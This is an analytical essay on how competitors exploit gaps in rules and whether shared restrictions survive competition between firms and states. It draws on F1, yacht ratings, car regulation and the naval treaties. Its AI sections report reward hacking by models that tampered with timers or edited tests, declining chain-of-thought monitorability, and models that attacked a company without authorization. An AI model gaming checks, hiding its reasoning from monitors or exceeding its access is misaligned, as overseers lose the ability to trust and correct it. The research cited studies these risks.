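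Niki Lauda won the Swedish Grand Prix in the car by more than half a minute. The governing body let the result stand, but rival teams objected so strongly that Brabham withdrew the car after that one race. The governing body then banned such fans.

### The double diffuser

A diffuser is a rising channel at the back of a car's floor that lowers the air pressure underneath. New rules for 2009 were supposed to reduce this effect so that cars could follow each other closely and overtake. One rule required bodywork behind the rear wheels' centre line to be no more than 175 mm above the floor if it was visible from beneath the car.

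Brawn, Toyota and Williams built a second channel above the first and fed it through gaps between two levels of the floor. The lower channel hid the roof of the upper one from view from below, so the height limit didn't apply to the upper channel. The rules also restricted holes in the floor, but the teams argued that a gap between two separate surfaces was not a hole in either.

Four rival teams appealed, and in April 2009 the sport's court of appeal ruled that the diffuser was legal. Brawn's Jenson Button won six of the first seven races and became champion. The diffuser can't have been the only reason, since Toyota and Williams also used the design but won no races that year, and Red Bull won the third race without it. Other teams soon copied the design, and a ban took effect only in 2011.

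Ross Brawn later said that in 2008 he had proposed tighter rules to the other teams, without telling them what he planned to build, and that they had rejected the proposal. A competitor may therefore understand a rule's gaps better than the people who write it.

### The 2026 dispute over compression ratios

An engine's compression ratio is the volume of a cylinder with the piston at the bottom divided by its volume with the piston at the top. A higher ratio gets more work from the same fuel. For 2026, Formula 1's limit on the ratio fell from 18 to 16. The FIA, the sport's governing body, said in a statement that this was one of the main ways the new rules were meant to attract new manufacturers.

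The FIA's October 2025 rules capped the engine's compression ratio at 16.0 and required it to be measured at ambient temperature (FIA, 2025). Noble reports in *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward* that Mercedes found a way to raise the ratio once the engine was hot. Mercedes called its engine fully legal, according to News4Jax's *There's been a change to F1's engine rules* (2026).

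*F1 compression ratio saga* describes the method that rivals suspected, a small extra chamber in the cylinder head, connected by a hole so narrow that the chamber doesn't fill properly at high temperatures. The chamber would not have to be large. Each cylinder sweeps about 267 cubic centimetres, so the space left above the piston is

267/(16 − 1) ≈ 17.8 cm³ at a ratio of 16, and 267/(18 − 1) ≈ 15.7 cm³ at a ratio of 18.

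A chamber of about 2 cm³ that counts toward the cylinder's volume in the cold test but barely fills during a race could make an engine with a legal compression ratio of 16 behave as if its ratio were 18.

Rivals estimated that Mercedes gained up to 13 horsepower, worth 0.3 to 0.4 seconds a lap, while the Mercedes team boss, Toto Wolff, put the gain at a couple of horsepower at most. In a textbook formula for an ideal engine, efficiency is 1 − r^(−0.4), where r is the compression ratio. Raising r from 16 to 18 increases efficiency from 67.0% to 68.5%, which would add about 12 horsepower to an engine producing 540. The rivals' figure is therefore plausible if the Mercedes engine reached 18 when hot, but nobody has shown that it did. At a ratio of 16.7, the gain would be between 4 and 5 horsepower.

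The FIA first defended the rule as written. Motorionline's *2026 Engines, Mercedes and Red Bull are "cold turkey"* quotes it as confirming that the limit and the measurement were based on "static conditions at room temperature". After rivals complained, the FIA proposed a second test at 130°C from 1 August 2026, then brought the date forward to 1 June in the version it adopted. The revised text, in the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), also bans any component that raises, or is designed to raise, the ratio above 16.0 while the engine is running.

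From 2027 the FIA plans to test engines only when hot, which may create a different loophole. Noble explains that the compression ratio of most engines falls as they warm up. Their makers could therefore exceed 16 when the engine is cold and still pass the test.

The hot test was also less strict than it sounded. F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026), a Hungarian report from November, explains that inspectors had to let the cylinder head cool before they could measure it safely. They also accepted ratios of up to 16.7. The checks found nothing irregular, but under these conditions that is weak evidence of how the engine behaved in a race.

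Mercedes driver Kimi Antonelli won the 2026 championship. As of mid-November, there had been no official finding that Mercedes broke the rules, according to TheJudge13's *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* (2026). F1VILÁG cites Italian press reports that from 2027 a sensor in the combustion chamber will measure the compression ratio while the engine runs. According to these reports, which the FIA had not confirmed, the sensor is expected to end the use of the Mercedes design and a similar one from Red Bull.

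### Yacht ratings and the 1979 Fastnet race

Distorting a design to suit a rule can also make it more dangerous. From about 1970, ocean-racing yachts of different sizes competed under the International Offshore Rule, which estimated each boat's speed from its measurements and gave slower boats a time allowance. The first term in its formula was

0.13 × L√S / √(B × D),

where L is the rated length, S the sail area, B the width and D the depth of the hull. Surveyors measured the hull only at certain points, so designers added bumps at those points. A bump that raised B by 5% lowered this term by 2.4% while hardly slowing the boat.

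The rule also treated stability as a source of speed, because a boat that resists tipping can carry more sail. It therefore gave a better rating to boats that tipped easily in a harbour test. This encouraged wide, light boats with less ballast low in the hull.

In August 1979 a storm struck the 303 boats in the Fastnet race, off the coasts of England and Ireland. Fifteen sailors died and crews abandoned 24 boats. The official inquiry, by two British sailing bodies, concluded that the common link between the deaths was the violence of the sea, and it did not blame the rating rule. But it found that about a third of the boats whose crews answered its questionnaire had rolled well past horizontal, and it raised concerns about the stability of some modern designs. American naval architects and racing officials later studied capsizing in more detail and found that wide, light boats are easier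 to capsize and more likely to stay upside down.

The rating rule therefore probably encouraged features that make a capsize more dangerous, although nobody can say how many of the 15 sailors would have survived in other boats. The rule-makers had not set out to regulate safety, but their rule penalized stability, so designers gave some of it up to get a better rating.

### Heavier cars in Japan

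Economists have measured the effect of rule exploitation most carefully in the Japanese car market. Japan set fuel-economy targets that fell in steps as a car's weight rose. Under the 2010 targets, a petrol car weighing 1,265 kg had to travel 16.0 km per litre, but one weighing 1,266 kg had to travel only 13.0 km. A manufacturer whose car weighed slightly less than 1,266 kg could therefore qualify for the lower target by adding a few kilograms.

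In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that many models were clustered just above the rule's weight thresholds. If manufacturers had ignored the thresholds, the number of models would have changed smoothly with weight. Ito and Sallee compared the actual distribution with a smooth curve fitted to weights away from the thresholds, and estimated that the rule had made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg.

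A heavier car burns more fuel, so the rule partly defeated its own purpose. It is also more dangerous to people in other vehicles. Ito and Sallee estimate that this extra danger costs about $1 billion a year, but their calculation is rough and relies on American estimates of how weight affects crash deaths.

A rule for design generators could have the same flaw if it varied with something the generator controls. For example, a city might allow eight joints on bridges shorter than 50 metres and twelve on longer ones. A generator that needed a ninth joint could then propose a bridge of 50.1 metres where 48 would do. A limit that rose gradually would remove the clustering just above 50 metres, but the generator would still gain a little by making every bridge longer.

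### What made rules harder to exploit

Rule-makers have found several ways to make exploitation harder, although each has a drawback. The first is to define what is banned by its purpose, as the FIA did when it banned components that function to raise the compression ratio. It made a smaller change of this kind to its rules on the fuel flow meter. The October 2025 version banned "intentional heating or chilling" of the meter, while the April 2026 version bans any device, system or procedure whose purpose is to change the meter's temperature.

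A rule that refers only to a part's purpose is still open to Brabham's argument that the forbidden effect is a by-product. The FIA's current rule on engine mountings deals with this by letting a part carry extra load between the engine and the rest of the car only if the load is incidental to the part's main purpose and no greater than that purpose reasonably requires. A similar rule in 1978 would have allowed Brabham's fan to suck only as hard as needed to cool the engine.

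For a design generator, a rule about effects would be easier to enforce than one about purposes, because it may be impossible to establish the purpose of a feature produced by a search program. But broad wording leaves designers unsure what they may build. The FIA (2026) can reduce this uncertainty by issuing guidance and clarifications, some of them binding, but doing so requires expert staff and gives them considerable discretion.

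Inspecting designs in use makes it harder to build something that behaves well only during a test. The FIA requires unlimited access to data from each car's electronic control unit before, during and after every track session. The compression-ratio rule had no such check in 2026. Manufacturers also drafted their own procedures for the test, following FIA instructions and subject to FIA approval, which weakens the separation between designing and checking that Göpfert and colleagues recommend. Inspection in use requires sensors, staff and access to data that companies would rather keep secret. It also comes too late for hazards that cause harm the first time they appear.

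A rule-maker can also limit how long an exploit is useful by changing the rules during a season. The fan car lasted one race and the double diffuser two seasons. Formula 1's *FIA's WMSC ratifies F1 regulatory changes for 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the FIA's council approved several updates to the 2026 rules in the middle of that year. But sudden changes hurt companies that invested in designs they had good reason to think were legal. If the change also needs their agreement, they can bargain over it. The manufacturers' vote on the compression-ratio test was unanimous, and Noble suggests that Mercedes may have chosen not to oppose the test because it expected to pass.

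Taking more measurements can also lead to more disputes. The FIA lets manufacturers with weaker engines make extra upgrades, so it has to estimate how good each engine is. In *Red Bull explains FIA engine review* (2026), Red Bull's team boss, Laurent Mekies, disputes that any data show the team's combustion engine is better than Mercedes's.

The most restrictive approach is to make everyone use the same part. Every Formula One car must have the same type of control unit, which has sealed components and runs only FIA-approved software, including any control programs that teams are allowed to write themselves. Teams can't gain an advantage by redesigning the part, but nobody can improve it either, and a fault in it could affect every car at once. A city that required one approved type of joint would have the same two problems.

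The evidence that these measures work is limited. The FIA often adopted them in response to a particular exploit, and the record would omit any gaps that rivals didn't notice. Formula One also has only a few manufacturers, each with a strong incentive to report the others, whereas a city reviewing footbridges has no rival engineers checking every proposal for exploits.

### Why stronger generators find more gaps

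A stronger search makes a fixed rule less effective, even if the set of possible designs stays the same. Suppose one design in a million exploits a gap in a rule. Engineers who try 1,000 designs at random have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A generator that tries 10 million is almost certain to find one, and will keep it if exploiting the gap improves the score. Real searches aren't random, but a better search should find gaps that improve the score in fewer attempts. The generator doesn't need to understand the rule's purpose or intend to defeat it.

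AI systems that write software sometimes exploit the rules used to score them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with the timer. On a larger set of more ordinary tasks, it exploited the scoring in only 0.7% of attempts. METR suggests the difference may be partly because o3 could see the full scoring program on the research tasks.

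*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the behaviour more directly by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognized them. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the experiment. Hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating to nearly zero.

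Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the rates may be different now. They also used tasks where cheating was easy or was the only way to pass, so the figures don't show how often a design generator would exploit a safety rule.

Hiding a test is harder when it is a law or a technical code, because companies need to know the rules they must follow. A city could publish its rules but keep secret which designs it will inspect closely and what extra tests it will run. The extra tests would have to serve the rules' published purpose, or companies could fairly complain that they had been judged by rules they didn't know.

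The city could also use a generator to test a draft rule before adopting it. Engineers would ask the generator for bridges that pass the draft but are as hard to inspect as possible, then close the gaps it found. This could be much faster than waiting for competitors to find them, since even the compression-ratio rule took months to amend. People would have to judge how hard the bridges were to inspect, because a generator that scored this with another proxy might exploit the proxy instead. A company with a stronger generator could still find gaps that the city's generator missed.

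## Whether restrictions survive competition between firms

A firm can drop a voluntary restriction instead of looking for a gap in it. Its rivals must then drop it too or risk losing customers.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell footbridge designs in a market worth 100 million euros a year, and each decides whether to restrict its generator to inspectable designs. If they make the same choice, each earns 50 million. If only one drops the restriction, its bridges are lighter and it takes g million of sales from the other. But unrestricted designs are more likely to contain a hazard that nobody noticed, so a firm that sells them can expect to pay an extra h million a year in compensation. One firm's earnings are then:

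| | Rival restricted | Rival unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restricted | 50 | 50 − g |
| Firm unrestricted | 50 + g − h | 50 − h |

Let g be 10 and h be 4. Dropping the restriction raises a firm's earnings from 50 million to 56 million if its rival keeps the restriction, and from 40 million to 46 million if its rival drops it. The firm gains 6 million whatever its rival does, so both firms drop the restriction. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm then earns 46 million when it would have earned 50 million if both had kept the restriction.

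If h rises to 12, dropping the restriction lowers earnings from 50 to 48 or from 40 to 38, so both firms keep it. The best choice changes when h equals g.

The size of g depends largely on the performance loss. Few customers would change supplier over the 2% of extra material that the first simplifications of the cantilever required, but many might over the 26% that the last ones required.

Firms that compete year after year may keep a restriction even when h is only 4. Suppose each firm keeps it only as long as the other does. A firm that drops it gains 6 million in the first year and then loses 4 million in every later year, when both earn 46 instead of 50. If the firm values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it keeps the restriction when

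4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 0.6.

Anyone can count the joints on a bridge, but rivals may take years to discover a change inside a generator. If the rival takes k years to notice, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.6. The firm then needs a δ of at least 0.77 for a delay of two years and 0.90 for five.

### Models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a harsher kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

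Suppose two teams both know that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind only if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can choose full safety without being overtaken only when its lead is at least e.

With μ at 2 and enmity e at 1, the average chance of disaster is about 42%. Halving the enmity reduces it to about 23%. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, n teams each choose a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1. With μ and e at their original values, two teams take no risk, but adding a third raises the chance of disaster to 33%.

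Information about who is ahead increases the danger in this model, but information about who is complying makes the restriction easier to sustain in the repeated game. Firms that want a restriction to last should therefore prefer to share evidence of compliance over evidence of their generators' capabilities.

In the race model, there is a single contest with one winner, no regulator and no way to punish a team that cuts corners. This is a poor description of the market for footbridges, where many firms win contracts and the losers can bid again. The model is closer to how some AI developers see their own position.

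Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model teams that develop AI over many rounds and copy whichever strategy does well. Whether unsafe development spreads depends on how soon a team can win and how likely a disaster is. Under some conditions, forcing everyone to be safe would leave society worse off, because the harm from delay would outweigh the risk avoided. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) modelled developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that making safety cheaper can lead developers to increase performance so much that the total risk rises. Similarly, firms might respond to a tool that made designs twice as easy to inspect by selling designs that were more than twice as complicated.

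### A live case: readable reasoning

AI companies already share a restriction that competition could erode. Their reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and other AI systems check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. This restricts the generator's reasoning rather than its designs, but a company that drops it faces a similar trade-off to one that drops restrictions on designs.

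*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, a type of neural network that passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it writes, so any longer reasoning has to go through the text. People can usually understand that text because models learn from human writing.

Korbak and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic writing as individuals, called the opportunity to monitor AI models' written reasoning fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could make that reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Developers might train the reasoning to look good, either directly or indirectly by training the answers to look good. New kinds of network might be able to reason without producing text.

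Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers make some sacrifices to keep the reasoning readable, for example by releasing an earlier version of a model if later training made it harder to monitor. Suppose the final version solves 74% of design tasks and the earlier one 70%, while a monitor misses 15% of the final version's misbehaviour and 5% of the earlier one's. By releasing the earlier version, the developer would give up four percentage points of performance to cut the share of missed misbehaviour by two thirds. But Korbak and colleagues would accept a small loss of readability if supervising the reasoning made a model much better behaved.

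### Deliberate abandonment and side effects

A company might abandon readable reasoning because it is expensive. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes "looped" Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing anything. Studies have found that these models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and many business customers complain about the price of the best models. Hidden reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy.

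OpenAI used a limited form of this method in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the longest path of calculation in the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

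Yet Astra's reasoning did become much harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability and describes Astra's reasoning as often shorter or nearly empty. OpenAI was confident that the new architecture had not caused the decrease, and told Mills (2026), for *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that the decrease was unintentional.

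A study by OpenAI researchers two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that readability can decline as a side effect. It found that models reason better without writing when their underlying language model predicts text better. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning reveals. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning.

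The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. When Astra came out, AISI warned that an earlier estimate of this kind might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

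The two kinds of loss need different remedies. Companies could prevent the deliberate kind by agreeing not to use heavily looped networks. That agreement would not prevent a decline caused by better text prediction, which every developer is trying to achieve. In the two-firm game, a restriction lasts as long as both firms choose it. But with better text prediction, written reasoning could become less and less useful to a reviewer even if every company kept having its models write it out.

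Companies may be able to restore some readability through further training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its answer. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't rewarded for fooling one. It improved monitoring in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It may work less well on a model that no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

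The line between the two kinds of loss isn't sharp. A company that measures a decline, publishes it and releases the model anyway has chosen to accept the decline, even if it never aimed for it. OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not specified the limit.

### The case for cooperation

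Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies are not bound to race each other into unsafe products. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company trusts the others to cooperate.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating on the others.
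- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

These conditions can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each firm does best by matching its rival. Let g be 10 and h be 8, and suppose that a firm that drops the restriction alone also loses a safety certificate worth 4 million. Against a restricted rival, it would earn 48 million by dropping the restriction and 50 million by keeping it, so it keeps it. Against an unrestricted rival, it would earn 42 million by dropping the restriction and 40 million by keeping it, so it drops it. The outcome is stable if both firms keep the restriction or both drop it. A firm should keep the restriction if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the certificate is worth 10 million, that threshold falls to 20%.

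False beliefs about rivals can therefore lead firms to abandon a restriction that they would all prefer to keep. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting such beliefs. Pachocki was trying to do this when he said, after the first reports about Astra, that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His colleague Micah Carroll has called for companies to agree on shared limits.

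Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests how companies could check on each other. Each company would report the "opaque serial depth" of its models, roughly the longest chain of calculation a model can perform without writing anything readable. The reports would cover internal models as well as released ones, because companies develop new architectures long before customers see them. Outsiders could verify the figures by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false figures, so companies would not have to reveal their architectures.

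Depth measures what the architecture allows, so it would miss a decline caused by better training. Redwood Research also suggests comparing a model's gain in unwritten reasoning with its gain in overall ability. If a new method raises unwritten reasoning by much more than would be expected from past trends, general progress probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

Companies have some selfish reason to cooperate, because they need to monitor their own models too. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls readable reasoning both a private and a public good, and expects companies to sacrifice too much of it by default. For example, suppose a company saves 10 million by making its model's reasoning unreadable, but this causes 6 million of harm to the company and 20 million to everyone else. The company gains 4 million, while the net loss to everyone, including the company, is 16 million.

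Cooperation also gets harder as the number of companies grows. If a company thinks each of its four rivals is independently 90% likely to keep an agreement, the chance that all four will keep it is only about 66%. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to without a regulator's involvement. Askell and colleagues see cooperation as a supplement for cases where customers, liability law and regulation don't make safety profitable.

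### Liability, insurance and certification

Liability law raises h only if victims can prove their case. Suppose an unrestricted design has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does 1,000 million euros of damage. If victims win compensation in 20% of cases, h is 4 million euros, and both firms in the original game drop the restriction. If they win in 60% of cases, h is 12 million euros, and both keep it.

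An opaque design can reduce its maker's liability by making it hard to show what went wrong. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorization, and one policy expert told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways to work out what had happened.

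The European Union's new Product Liability Directive partly corrects this. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the maker disproves it. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.

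The directive gives companies a reason to prefer understandable designs, though it doesn't require them. A company can more easily rebut a presumption if it can trace how its pump controller works. But makers of opaque designs may benefit from an exception that, in most cases, lets a company escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may limit this defence.

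The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, does more to reward conventional designs. Machinery that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. For some types of hazardous machinery, manufacturers can certify their own products if they follow the standards fully, but otherwise need an outside body to assess them. Safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour always need an outside assessment. These rules apply whether a person or an AI system designed the machine, and whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

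Liability also has little effect on a firm that can't pay. If the firm in the example is worth only 300 million euros, it can't pay more than that, so h is only 3.6 million even with a 60% chance of losing in court. Compulsory insurance can fix this, because an insurer that may have to pay the full amount will charge for the full risk. Insurers may also charge more for designs whose risks they can't estimate, which would favour conventional designs with known failure records. But if insurers had no past claims to learn from, they could easily set the price too low.

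### Which shared restrictions have lasted

Restrictions have survived in several industries for different reasons:

| Shared restriction | Main reason firms kept to it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scan chains in chips | Saved chip makers money | Became normal practice |
| US boiler code (1915) | Law, with support from insurers | Still in use, with revisions |
| Standard diagnostic port in US cars (1996) | Law | Still required |
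| MISRA C in car software | Carmakers asked their suppliers to follow it | Still in use |
| Second manufacturers for Intel processors | Large buyers insisted on them | Intel stopped with its 386 chip in 1985 |
| Removable phone batteries | Convenience for users | Most makers dropped them in the 2010s |

Chip makers adopted scan chains without outside pressure, but boiler makers needed it to follow a common code. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring and inspecting American boilers in 1866, but owners did not have to buy its policies. The engineering profession's code became hard to avoid only when states wrote it into law.

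The diagnostic port is the closest of these to a rule requiring readable designs. Carmakers had each used their own connectors and fault codes, which made it harder for independent mechanics to diagnose cars. American emissions rules required a common port and common fault codes from the 1996 model year. Every carmaker had to bear the same small cost, so none lost sales to a rival that left the port out.

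Buyers can enforce a restriction only while they can buy from someone else. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, it wanted a second company to be able to make the chip, so Intel had to share its design with AMD. By 1985, so much software depended on Intel's processors that buyers could hardly refuse the 386, and Intel did not share that design.

Phone batteries show how a useful restriction can disappear even if many customers like it. Sealing the battery in made phones slimmer and easier to waterproof. Customers noticed these benefits in the shop, but the difficulty of replacing the battery only became inconvenient years later. Since June 2025, EU rules have required phones to have user-replaceable batteries, unless the phone is waterproof and its battery is durable enough.

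Inspectable designs have a similar weakness, because buyers see the performance at once and may never see the hazard that a review prevented. But these designs also have private benefits, such as easier repairs and faster reviews, so firms may keep the restriction where it reduces performance only slightly. Where it reduces performance a lot, a city could require inspectable bridges in its contracts. It would have to do so while at least two suppliers could still design them, since a single remaining supplier could refuse, as Intel did.

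## Whether restrictions survive competition between states

A city can impose a restriction through its contracts and a government through its laws, but no authority can impose one on rival governments, so they have to agree on it and check each other's compliance. The best historical test is the series of naval treaties from 1922 to 1936, which limited the design of each warship as well as the size of each fleet. Governments signed them to save money and limit fighting strength, so the treaties are evidence of how long rivals keep to design limits, but not of whether such limits help reviewers.

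### The limits on warships

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and set limits for each new ship:

| Type of ship | Largest size | Largest gun calibre |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons | 16 inches (406 mm) |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons | 8 inches (203 mm) |
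| Cruiser | 10,000 tons | 8 inches (203 mm) |

Naval Gazing (2018) explains that the gun limit for carriers was meant to stop anyone from adding a flight deck to a battleship and calling it a carrier. According to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, the treaty's five signatories also had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships.

A ship gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the treaty had to define which weight counted towards the limit. It used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel or spare boiler water. A designer could therefore increase a ship's fuel load without using up much of the limit.

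### How designers worked within the limits

The treaty (FCDO, 1924) allowed Britain two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each. Their designers put all nine 16-inch guns ahead of the bridge so that the thickest armour could cover less of the hull's length. No earlier British battleship had this layout. A limit on weight can therefore make designs less conventional, as the limit on joints did with trusses.

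The cruiser limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns matched an existing British class, but navies soon treated it as a target and built their new cruisers right up to it. According to Weapons and Warfare, this was a problem for Britain, which wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire and couldn't afford that many of the largest size. Britain tried to get the limits lowered in 1927 and 1930.

The London treaty of 1930 capped the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Japan had already built its full share. It then built the Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, which that cap didn't cover. From 1939, after the treaties had lapsed, Japan replaced the guns with ten 8-inch guns on each ship.

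The London treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan built torpedo boats below that threshold and gave them the weapons of a larger ship, which made them top-heavy. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing about 100 of its crew. Its designers, like those of the ocean-racing yachts, had given up stability to do well under a rule that wasn't about safety.

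Germany had a separate limit. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed after the First World War, allowed it to replace its old battleships only with ships of up to 10,000 tons. The victors expected slow ships for coastal defence. German designers instead used diesel engines and welded hulls to save weight, and fitted six 11-inch guns. The resulting "pocket battleships" could outgun any treaty cruiser and outrun nearly every battleship. France responded by building two larger, faster ships to hunt them.

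### Ships that exceeded the limits

Several ships were also much heavier than their governments admitted:

| Ship | Country and year completed | Official tonnage | Actual tonnage (approximate) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zara | Italy, 1931 | 10,000 | 11,900 | 19% |
| Admiral Graf Spee | Germany, 1936 | 10,000 | 12,300 | 23% |
| Littorio | Italy, 1940 | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% |
| Bismarck | Germany, 1940 | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |

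The United States instead relied on its interpretation of the treaty. The treaty let it convert two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The navy built them at about 36,000 tons, citing a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons of protection when a country modernized an old capital ship.

The treaties did not provide for inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites a 1932 assessment in which the British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small overruns but expected them to detect large ones easily. Britain got a rare chance to check in 1936, when Zara's sister ship Gorizia entered a dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs and turned out to be well over the limit. The ship had been in service for more than four years by then, so an overrun of nearly a fifth could evidently go unconfirmed for years.

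### How the system ended

Japan wanted a fleet as large as Britain's or America's. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a replacement that cut the gun limit for battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if Japan or Italy refused to join. Japan refused, and the United States gave its new battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had followed the new limit early by ordering 14-inch guns for its next five battleships, and it kept them to avoid a delay, so it ended up with weaker guns.

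In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. Japan hid the construction behind screens, and American intelligence still thought during the war that the guns were 16-inch. The Admiralty was therefore partly wrong to trust in spies when it said in 1932 that there could be no real doubt about the size of a ship's guns.

The naval treaties nevertheless had a large effect. According to *Warships after Washington*, the 1922 treaty effectively banned new battleships for a decade and shifted attention to large cruisers. Coe and Vaynman add that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, though they kept arming in other ways. They attribute the treaties' collapse to political changes in Germany and Japan.

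### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so seldom agree to limit weapons when an agreement could spare both sides the expense. A country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, so fear of cheating does not fully explain it. But these inspectors would also see the country's other military secrets.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement if

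[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. G is the gain from having the weapon, k is the cost of trying, and S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

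Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The agreement then holds if τ is at least 33% when λ is 0.1, or at least 88% when λ is 0.2. A design generator that sped up weapons development would raise λ, so states would have to watch each other much more closely.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. If inspections reveal too much, the watching state may do better by using what it learns to attack or to build countermeasures. If this happens whenever τ exceeds 60%, an agreement is possible when λ is 0.1 but not when it is 0.2.

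This explains why the treaties between the world wars covered large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build and looked nothing like a civilian ship, so states relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so a limit on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed its low stocks of war material, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

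Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to check a ban on medium-range nuclear missiles, then realized that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty instead relied on more limited inspections, including the use of a sensor to check whether missiles leaving one factory were of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

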